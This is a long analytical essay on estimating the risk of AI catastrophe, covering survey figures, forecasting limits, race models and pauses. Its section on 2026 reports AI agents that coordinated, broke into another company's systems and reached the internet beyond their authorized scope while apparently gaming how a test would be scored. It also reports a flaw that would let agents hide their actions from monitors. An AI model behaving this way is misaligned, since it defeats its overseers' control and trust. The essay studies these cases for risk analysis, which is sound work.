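People who want superintelligence soon can also fall for a Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's first model of the launch decision, 1,400 extra years of life justify a 97% risk of killing everyone. If someone promised a million years instead, the same formula would justify a 99.996% risk, and an even longer life would justify a higher one. Discounting future years at 3% limits the justifiable risk to about 45%, even if the promised life is endless.

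## How likely is the catastrophe, and how speculative is it still?

The Pascal's mugging objection matters much less if the catastrophe has a substantial chance of happening. Nobody can measure the probability, and estimates differ by factors of a hundred or more, but some are easier to defend than others. The behavior of AI systems in 2026 also provides evidence on points that used to be pure speculation.

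### When the calculation may be wrong

Extremely small probability estimates are the hardest to defend, as a dispute about particle physics illustrates. Before the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva started up in 2008, some people feared that its collisions would create a black hole that could swallow the Earth. Physicists thought this practically impossible. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who had co-written a safety study, spoke at Oxford of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰.

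Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a figure of this kind is the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The argument may contain a mistake, and the chance of a mistake can be far larger than the figure. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

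where P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true. Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion (10⁻⁹). There is one chance in 1,000 that the report contains a serious error, and the risk would be 1% if it did. The first term is still about 10⁻⁹, but the second is 0.001 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁵. The overall risk is therefore about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the report's figure. If the report had said 10⁻⁴⁰, the overall risk would be the same, because practically all of it comes from the possibility of error.

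One in 1,000 is a modest estimate of how often scientists' work is flawed. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though a mistake can kill a patient.

Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Marshall Islands. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it released 15. They understood the physics well enough, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, an ingredient that supplied most of the energy. Fallout hit nearby islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died.

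Physicists had also made a mistake about an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York. An important part of its safety case put the risk of one kind of disaster at less than two in a billion a year, because cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe and have not destroyed the Moon or the stars. In 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in this argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would see much the same evidence even if most planets had been destroyed. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk even lower, below one in a trillion a year.

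A conclusion is more reliable when several independent arguments support it. Mangano's study of black holes gave three: they should evaporate at once, any that did not evaporate should be unable to lose their electric charge, and any that were dangerous to the Earth would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still observe. Each argument matters only if the ones before it fail. If each had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of all three being wrong would be one in a billion.

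Skeptics about superintelligence do not have arguments this strong. Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion draws on the history of research productivity, which is much less secure than particle physics. Someone persuaded by his case could reasonably call the explosion unlikely, but to put its probability at one in a billion, they would have to be almost certain that the case had no serious flaw. The philosopher who was 95% sure of her refutation used the same formula to reach her estimate of 0.5%.

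The formula also requires an estimate of the risk if the argument fails, and there is rarely much evidence for that number. Ord and his co-authors consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since no proof of safety is perfect. They reply that nobody can describe how dropping a pencil would destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as dangerous as letting go. People have at least described how superintelligence might cause a catastrophe.

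None of this makes a moderate estimate more accurate. Ord and his co-authors note that allowing for error might change a 10% risk only to 10.001%. Allowing for error also lowers estimates close to certainty. Suppose someone as confident as Yudkowsky and Soares makes an argument that implies a 99% risk. If the argument has a 20% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 10% if it were, the overall risk is about 81%. Anyone whose estimate is near 0% or 100% should move toward the middle, but the formula still allows a very wide range of estimates.

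### Whether anyone can give a number

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually like earlier technologies, argue that governments should ignore all current estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they look for three things that could justify such an estimate: a record of similar events, a reliable theory, and a forecaster with a proven record.

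Insurers can price car accidents because they have records of past accidents by similar drivers. People have proposed estimating the risk of extinction by AI through comparisons with extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly industrial accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

Scientists can make a good estimate of the risk from asteroids without a record of catastrophes. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Scientists can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. This works because an asteroid impact is a purely physical process. The blogger titotal explains in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*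 why the same method would fail for AI. An extrapolation from the few deaths that AI has caused would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but it would be based on present systems, not the future ones that people worry about.

People might still trust the personal judgment of a forecaster who had often been right, but Narayanan and Kapoor show that an ordinary track record is very weak evidence of skill at estimating small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never goes below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. To be confident that the first was better, we would need on the order of 100 million forecasts with one common scoring method, the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with another, the Brier score. Underestimating is much riskier for a forecaster's reputation than overestimating.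 If she gives an event no chance and it happens, her penalty under the logarithmic score is infinite.

This objection is strong against anyone who claims to know that the risk is 1% and not 0.01%, but weaker against larger estimates. By Narayanan and Kapoor's formula, about ten thousand forecasts would be enough to expose a forecaster who never gave a probability below 10%. But the forecasts would have to concern similar events, and success at predicting elections is poor evidence of skill at predicting extinction.

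Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and someone who already worries about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting it. Skeptics may have biases too. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but set those reasons aside because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict other people's freedom.

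Some writers treat uncertainty about AI as a reason not to worry. In 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody had foreseen the effects of fire or the printing press, that nobody can foresee those of AI, and that people should go ahead with developing it. Scott Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, replied that "we have no idea what will happen" does not imply "it will be fine". In his example, if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, people would have no idea what would happen but would have good reason to worry.

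Cowen might answer that of perhaps a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture, none has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. Alexander counters that about a dozen human species have given rise to a more intelligent successor, and that the successor replaced its predecessor every time. That comparison suggests a risk near 100%. We can't rely on either estimate until someone explains why its comparison is the right one.

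Alexander's own estimate is 33%. He says that if you know nothing about a statement, you should give it a probability of 50%. But the answer depends on how people divide up the possibilities, as he points out elsewhere in the same essay, so ignorance doesn't justify 50% any more than it justifies zero. For example, a ball that may be red or not red has a 50% chance of being red, but if it may be red, blue or green, the chance seems to be a third.

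His reply came before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and does not refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that AI will be safe, and they recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible. But they claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk, and whether a good policy should also help if the risk is high.

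A government also cannot avoid the question by refusing to estimate the risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger, too, had no large statistical trials to rely on. The essay argues that rough, disputed probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options. A government that spends nothing on AI safety is acting as though the risk were below the break-even probability, even if no official has estimated it.

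Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it is illegitimate for a state to limit people's freedom because of a number that nobody can explain. This is a serious objection to basing a permanent ban on a survey average, but a much weaker objection to funding research on that basis.

### What researchers and forecasters say

The most widely quoted figures come from a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. In one question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version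 of the question, and that their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%.

AI Impacts conducted the next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, with some giving 100%. He concludes that the experts disagree too much for an outsider to defer to them.

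AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses (about 10%), and analyzed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. In its *FAQ* about the surveys, AI Impacts answers a related criticism by noting that 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it. This shows that few people gave up halfway, but it tells us little about those who never began. About half the respondents in the latest survey put the risk at 10% or more. If everyone who ignored the invitation would have given a lower number, the share among everyone invited would be only about 5%. That assumption is extreme, but with such a low response rate we cannot exclude a large bias in either direction. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences that AI Impacts used to find people.

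The respondents' expertise is also only partly relevant. A researcher who knows how to train a neural network may have no special knowledge of how governments would react to a dangerous one.

The Forecasting Research Institute took a more careful approach in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which it ran in late 2022 and reported on in 2023. AI experts and superforecasters (people with training or proven skill in prediction) spent months trying to persuade one another. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Few people changed their minds, although the organizers offered money for persuading others. When Narayanan and Kapoor examined the participants' reasons, they found mostly the kind of speculation that anyone might offer. They would trust the superforecasters more than the AI experts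 if they had to choose, but their argument about track records applies to both groups.

People can also agree on a number because they have copied it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers that 241 language models from 33 developers gave to the AI Impacts question. Their median was 10%, the same as in the latest survey of researchers. The models probably learned this answer from articles about such surveys, so their agreement adds almost no evidence.

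People may also attend an event on AI risk because they are already worried about it. Before one such public event at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a similar question was between 40% and 60%, roughly ten times the figure from the 2023 survey. The organizers attribute much of the gap to the kind of people who attended, though they had also changed the question's wording.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts on 24 risks from AI. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years if nothing much changed. But the study counted more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, so these figures are almost no help in estimating the chance of extinction. By the estimate in Shulman and Thornley's paper, Covid-19 cost the United States alone 160 times that $100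 billion.

Researchers at AI companies have given some of the highest estimates. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the leading companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, supported him and put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects other estimates from the same period. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no timeframe, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, another prominent researcher, gave no figure but said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control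 very soon.

These people know more than outsiders about unreleased systems, and some have publicly criticized their own employer or industry. But reporters tend to quote those who are alarmed, and nobody has published a matching list of employees who think the risk is negligible. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

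Portfolio cites another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern when asked an open question. But someone can think there is a 10% chance of disaster eventually and still worry more about disinformation this year.

### Medians, averages and chains of steps

Someone who is unsure of the probability has to choose how to summarize that uncertainty. In a competition essay, *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates estimates the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. He mainly argues that averages mislead when the probability depends on several steps, each of which might be very likely or very unlikely. He thinks the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

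To illustrate his point with invented numbers, suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, each with either a 10% or a 90% chance of happening, and we can't tell which. There are eight equally likely combinations. In four of them, at least two steps are unlikely, and the chance of catastrophe is below 1%. In three, one step is unlikely and the chance is about 8%. In the last, all three steps are likely and the chance is 73%. The average is 12.5%, which is higher than the chance in seven of the eight combinations.

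Bates's presentation of the result is useful because it shows that most of the danger comes from a few possible worlds, and that finding out which world we live in would be very valuable. But someone who must act before finding out should use the average probability, 12.5%, because expected loss depends on it. A small chance that the risk is large still adds to that average, even if the risk is probably small.

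The same does not automatically hold for a survey average. A mean of 18.3% treats every respondent's opinion as equally credible, including that of someone who answered 100%. Someone who distrusts extreme answers has a good reason to prefer the median, but should not choose it merely because the mean is inconvenient.

### From a survey answer to a bet

We need to know what period these answers cover before we can compare them with the cost of a precaution. The AI Impacts question has no deadline, so a researcher who expects superintelligence in 2090 can answer 10% and see no danger in this decade. Shulman and Thornley's calculation covers only ten years, and in it $10 billion spent on reducing AI risk must lower that risk by about one in 65,000 to pay for itself. The table below spreads each median evenly over time, treating the AI Impacts answer as a risk over a century, and shows what share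 of the risk the $10 billion would have to remove.

| Group | Median | Middle half of answers | Risk per decade, if steady | Share that $10 billion must remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 survey | 10%, no deadline | 1% to 25% | 1% | 0.15% |
| AI experts, tournament | 3% by 2100 | 0.25% to 12% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Superforecasters, tournament | 0.38% by 2100 | near 0 to 1% | 0.05% | 3% |

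Even the superforecasters' median supports the small research budget if the money can remove a thirtieth of the risk. Someone who agrees with them can still reject the spending, but has to argue that AI safety research is not that effective. (The comparison is rough, since the survey counts a permanent loss of control even if everyone survives, while Shulman and Thornley count events that kill at least 5 billion people.)

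Larger budgets are harder to justify. In Jones's baseline model, counting every year of sacrifice, spending on safety is worthwhile only if the initial risk over a ten-year period is above about 3.3%. None of the median estimates comes close to that if the risk is spread evenly over the century, but Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is well above it. So the choice between a modest budget and a huge one depends at least as much on when the danger comes as on the total risk.

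Another problem is that the break-even formula requires the probability of catastrophe without the precaution, while survey respondents may assume that somebody will act. One of Hanania's readers points out that optimistic forecasters may expect governments to ban or restrict the most dangerous systems. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argues that if people were sure to deflect any asteroid headed for Earth, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection program for that reason. The same reader doubts that anyone can even define a future without precautions for AI, since companies try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them.

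People also interpret the same number differently. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. They would call someone an optimist only if that person's estimate were about a thousand times lower.

### A poor record on the pace of progress

Predictions about AI's progress can be checked, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider them a better use of forecasting. The experts' record suggests that they have been too cautious. In 2016, respondents to AI Impacts' survey gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, which was 45 years away. By 2023 the date had moved to 2047, and by the end of 2024 it was 2042, which was 18 years away.

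Someone who had used the evidence perfectly in 2016 would not have expected to revise the date so far in one direction. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) similarly concludes that recent results on tests of AI ability suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Yet the experts surveyed already expect more progress than the public does in most of their forecasts.

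However, the AI Impacts dates are not very stable. When the same survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, which sounds almost equivalent, the median date was 2098, 56 years later. AI Impacts does not know why the answers differ so much, so anyone who cites 2042 should also mention 2098.

Experts could underestimate progress without underestimating the chance of catastrophe, since systems could become powerful sooner and still be controllable. But faster progress leaves less time to learn how to control them, and it moves any risk into the near future, where it matters most for present budgets. In the spring of 2026, the institute also asked experts about an AI-caused disaster that would kill at least 10% of humanity. A Bloomberg article that discussed these surveys, published in Greek by Insider.gr, concluded that AI will "probably not" kill us all, but described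 the odds as disturbingly high.

### What AI systems did in 2026

Until recently, most evidence about AI systems escaping control came from thought experiments such as Vinge's prisoner in the house. In July 2026, evidence came from a real incident at OpenAI. The company was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The researchers running the test did not know about the break-in. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (L.A. Times, 2026) reports that 700 agents were involved.

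In August, OpenAI and METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published reports that described gaps in OpenAI's testing procedures and showed that hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. According to OpenAI's report, the attack took place between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had announced the break-in four days earlier. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

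The July attack is direct evidence on two disputed points. Richards and his co-authors argued that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous system, and Narayanan and Kapoor proposed limiting what AI can access and monitoring what it does. But the limits failed, and monitoring revealed the problem only after the attack was over. The agents also cooperated on a large scale without being told to, which makes it harder to assume that many AI systems would keep one another in check.

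The incident is much weaker evidence that AI systems seek power. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored. They had been given a hacking task, so the hacking itself was not surprising, but the breach showed that they would pursue a narrow goal by means OpenAI had not authorized. Skeptics can reasonably compare it with an industrial accident that leads to better safeguards. People who fear superintelligence reply that they have always expected systems that pursue a goal without regard for anything else, not systems driven by hatred or ambition. What happened in July is consistent with both views.

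In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. The problem had not disappeared, but this time OpenAI found it before release and held the model back, which is how people are supposed to control such systems. Neither event shows whether testing would catch a system clever enough to behave well while being tested.

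### How far AI can improve itself

The case for an intelligence explosion depends on AI doing AI research, and the evidence for this is mixed. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* describes systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that proposes and tests changes to its own code, some of which make it better at finding further changes. This is a small-scale version of the mechanism Good described in the 1960s. The article adds that such results do not by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. In Davidson's model, such an acceleration also depends on how fast improvements become harder to find.

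AI systems have become much better at difficult intellectual work. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published a collection of mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. OpenAI acknowledged that some may contain errors, but the collection is hard to reconcile with Floridi's 2016 claim that nobody had any idea how to begin building true AI. Mathematics is a favorable case, however, because a computer can check many proofs in seconds, while checking a new drug or a military strategy takes much longer.

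A small survey in early October found researchers divided. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had worked on papers about AI, and the Romanian site Playtech reported the results in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). About 26% thought AI could already improve itself with little human help, and another 21% expected this within two years. Only 6% thought superintelligence existed, and just over half thought even AI at the level of a well-trained person would require a fundamental breakthrough. About 30% considered it very plausible that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, while 8% found it not plausible at all. With so few respondents, each of these percentages could be off by several points.

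The experts closest to the subject treat acceleration as a serious possibility. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) was co-written by the chief scientist of OpenAI, a co-founder of Anthropic, and academics such as Hinton and Bengio. According to the magazine Exame, the paper cites tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Even then, it would still be uncertain whether the resulting gains would keep growing.

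### The steps that remain untested

Even an AI system that was smarter than people and had escaped their control would need some way to kill them all or take power permanently. How it would do so is the most speculative part of the argument. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that scientific claims must be possible to disprove. If a company promises to put people on Mars, anyone can check whether it has a vehicle that could get there, but predictions of extinction contain few details to check.

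The scenario people mention most often is an artificial disease. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI forecasts, thinks a superintelligent system could trick a person into making one, since scientists already ask AI for advice about experiments. Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, doubts this. He says biological work requires doing many steps correctly and in order, and that if computers could do this reliably, designing drugs would be easy. Making and spreading a disease would bring further difficulties.

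Xing's objection applies well to present systems, but Larsen was talking about a much more capable system. A superintelligence would by definition plan such work better than the best biologists. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks also applies here, though, since experiments take time and equipment breaks no matter how clever the planner is. Nobody knows how much of the difficulty intelligence alone could overcome.

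There is similarly little evidence about whether an AI system could stay free once people tried to contain it. OpenAI's agents escaped while nobody was watching, and OpenAI moved to contain them when it found out. For humans to lose control permanently, AI systems would have to survive a determined effort to shut them down, and either secure their own electricity and hardware or persuade enough people to provide them.

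The events of 2026 can raise a skeptic's estimate by only a limited amount. Suppose that in 2025 she gave a 20% chance that large groups of AI systems would ever break out of a company's controls unnoticed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if they did, for an overall estimate of 0.2%. The Hugging Face incident makes the first step certain, so her overall estimate should rise fivefold, to 1%. It should rise further only if the incident also changes her mind about the later steps, for example because the agents cooperated better than she expected. Someone who already thought such a breakout was almost inevitable has much less reason to change her estimate.

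Researchers can safely test some of the later steps, such as whether AI systems behave differently when they think nobody is watching, or how much of a laboratory's work they can plan correctly. But nobody can safely test whether a superintelligent system would take permanent control of the world. Khlaaf is right that this makes the prediction hard to disprove, but it also makes it just as hard to confirm in advance that people would keep control.

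## Would precaution work, and at what price?

Even a 50% chance of catastrophe would not justify a precaution that left the chance at 50%. For AI, the share of the risk that a precaution would remove is about as uncertain as the risk itself. That share also varies between precautions, so a person can favor one and reject another without changing her estimate of the risk.

### Four kinds of precaution

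| Measure | Main price | Can people undo it? | What it could achieve | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Money and skilled staff | Yes, by cutting the budget | Better ways to control AI | Results come too late, or developers ignore them |
| Outside evaluation | Staff time and some risk to trade secrets | Yes | Evaluators find faults that a developer missed or hid | Companies prepare for the test, or evaluators can't stop anything |
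| Coordinated slowdown | Later benefits and lost sales | Yes, except for the lost time | More time for research and evaluation | Rivals refuse to join, or cheat |
| Ban | The benefits of superintelligence, plus worldwide enforcement | In law, yes; in practice it may be hard | Nearly all the danger goes away while the ban holds | Someone builds it secretly, or officials abuse their powers |

Safety research costs less than a slowdown or a ban, but its findings protect people only once developers use them. The research also takes staff away from other work. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees.

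Outside evaluators have already found faults. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

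Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to go further and let a regulator block dangerous models. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports mandatory audits but doubts they would restrain a company determined to get around them. He also writes that AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

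A slowdown requires something that everyone can measure. *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of the UA.News article, describes two legal limits that Amodei considered. One would cap the computing power that companies use to improve AI. The other, which he prefers, would forbid them to train or deploy systems above a certain level of ability without matching safeguards. OpenAI would also restrict how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, raising the limit as safeguards improve. It suggests tracking perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but its chief scientist concedes that companies calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare.

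Some American lawmakers want a ban instead. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Such a ban would reduce the danger far more than any of the other measures if every country obeyed it. If only the United States did, the ban might mainly change who builds the first superintelligent system.

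### What waiting is worth

A company that delays launching a superintelligent system can still launch it later, but may be unable to take it back once it has launched. If better information is coming, keeping that choice open has a value of its own, which economists call option value.

Suppose a company's launch is worth 100 if the system is harmless and −1000 if it is catastrophic, and the chance of catastrophe is 5%. Launching today has an expected value of 95 − 50 = 45. Now suppose a year of testing would detect half of all dangerous systems without raising false alarms, and the delay reduces the value by 5. If the company cancels the launch when the test finds a danger, the expected value of waiting is 95 − 25 − 5 = 65. The gain of 20 depends entirely on being able to cancel, because a company that would launch whatever the test showed would lose 5 by waiting.

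A company that waits loses this gain if a rival launches an equally risky system during the year and takes all the benefits. The company that waited still faces the 5% danger, an expected loss of 50. Waiting is better for it only if the chance of such a launch is below about 17%.

For humanity as a whole, however, waiting is at least as good as launching if the rival's system is no more dangerous, because people get the same benefits whichever company supplies them. If the rival's system has a 10% chance of causing catastrophe, waiting is worse once the rival is more than about 27% likely to launch. A company that says it must hurry for everyone's safety therefore has to show that its rival is likely to launch and that the rival's system is considerably more dangerous than its own.

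A government can end a delay quickly, but people who die during it would miss the benefits that Bostrom hopes superintelligence will bring. At today's death rate, about 0.09% of people would die during a six-week delay. If the risk of catastrophe were 10%, the delay would have to remove about a hundredth of that risk to be worthwhile for people now alive. A 90-day delay would have to remove about a fiftieth, and a ten-year delay about three-quarters. These figures overstate the harm of waiting if superintelligence would not prevent nearly all deaths.

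A company that waits may also lose its lead, and if it can't catch up, it will have less influence over how others build AI. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's remark that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a pause of a few months could be enough to lose the lead.

Preparing to slow AI development sacrifices much less than actually slowing it. In June 2026, Anthropic said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (quoted in manton, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, 2026). A public letter in July similarly called for preparing for a possible slowdown (discussed in Mowshowitz, *The Pacing of the Frontier*). Governments can train inspectors and write emergency powers into law before deciding whether to use them. Without those preparations,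 a government that saw clear signs of danger might take months to act.

### Why a shared danger may not stop a race

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the fear of extinction may not make every competitor careful, because a competitor that holds back is just as exposed to the danger. His model has two players, such as the United States and China, racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all the intellectual work people can.

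The player that deploys first pays an investment I. With probability π, the system is safe and has a value V, of which the other player gets a share S. Otherwise each player suffers a loss D. Their expected payoffs are

first to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares the two payoffs to decide whether to go first. If the winner takes everything (S = 0), going first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

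With V = 100, D = 1000, I = 10 and an 80% chance that the system is safe, the first player expects −130 and the second −200. Both expect to lose, but going first is better by 70. Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 12.5 to 262.5, and a planner who counted both players' losses would wait until the prize was worth 512.5. A greater catastrophe widens the region because it raises the prize needed to make deployment worthwhile, but not the prize needed to make players race.

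Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't attack can hope to stay safe. The more destructive a war would be, the more reason each side has to hold back.

Distrust makes the race worse. If a player thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, it expects a payoff of −300 from letting the rival go first, and the advantage of racing rises from 70 to 170. The players who fear catastrophe most can then have the most reason to hurry. Tan cites Amodei as an example of this reasoning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), however, Amodei denies that Anthropic's strategy is to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He says it aims to set an example that competitors will copy, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

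Tan's main result depends on comparing going first with going second. He treats it as given that the rival will deploy if the player waits. If both might hold back, the same figures give a different picture:

| | Rival would deploy | Rival would hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −130 | −130 |
| Wait | −200 | 0 |

A player should now race only if it thinks the rival is more than 65% likely to deploy. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, that threshold would be 96.5%. So the size of the danger matters as long as each side thinks the other might show restraint. Tan notes a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organization RAND, which found that cooperation can be stable when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. He says their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way.

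Inspections could help by showing each side that the other is holding back. Tan expects them to calm the race while both sides are far from success, but warns that they could set off a final sprint if one side learned that the other was about to win. He would therefore combine inspections with changes to the payoffs, such as a treaty that gives the loser part of the prize. In this example, the loser's share would have to be about 49% to delay deployment until the planner would approve it. With an equal split, neither side would want to deploy even a perfectly safe system, because whoever went first would make the whole investment and get the same reward as the other.

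Tan also proposes that developers post a deposit and forfeit it if they deploy without a safety certificate. He puts the ideal deposit at 2D, twice the cost of the catastrophe (2,000 in the example), and accepts that nobody could pay that much for a global one. But in his formula, the developer loses the deposit only if the system turns out to be unsafe. If the developer forfeits it for any uncertified launch, as he describes, 400 would be enough. A deposit scaled to human extinction would still be impossible to raise, but the lower requirement makes the idea more practical for smaller disasters.

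### Pauses in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A report summarized by Fudan University gives the usual reason: a company that stops alone falls behind without making the world much safer. The report's proposal is for companies in several countries to stop together and verify one another's compliance.

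That autumn, the companies seemed to move toward such an agreement. On September 12, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and cooperation with China on safety. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But later that month, the Associated Press reported that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. The companies therefore had no government willing to make the slowdown binding.

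OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September, after one of them got onto the internet without permission. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI resumed training on October 1 after making repairs.

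Anthropic then delayed the main training of its next model from November to at least January, though no incident had prompted it. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that the company also began waiting 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. He compares the wait to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away.

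These decisions show that companies can stop for days or weeks, and that even a short pause can lead to useful repairs. They also contradict a simple reading of Tan's prediction that a limited disaster would not slow the race. Tan makes an exception for a disaster that leads governments to change the payoffs, and Amodei's proposed law might change them.

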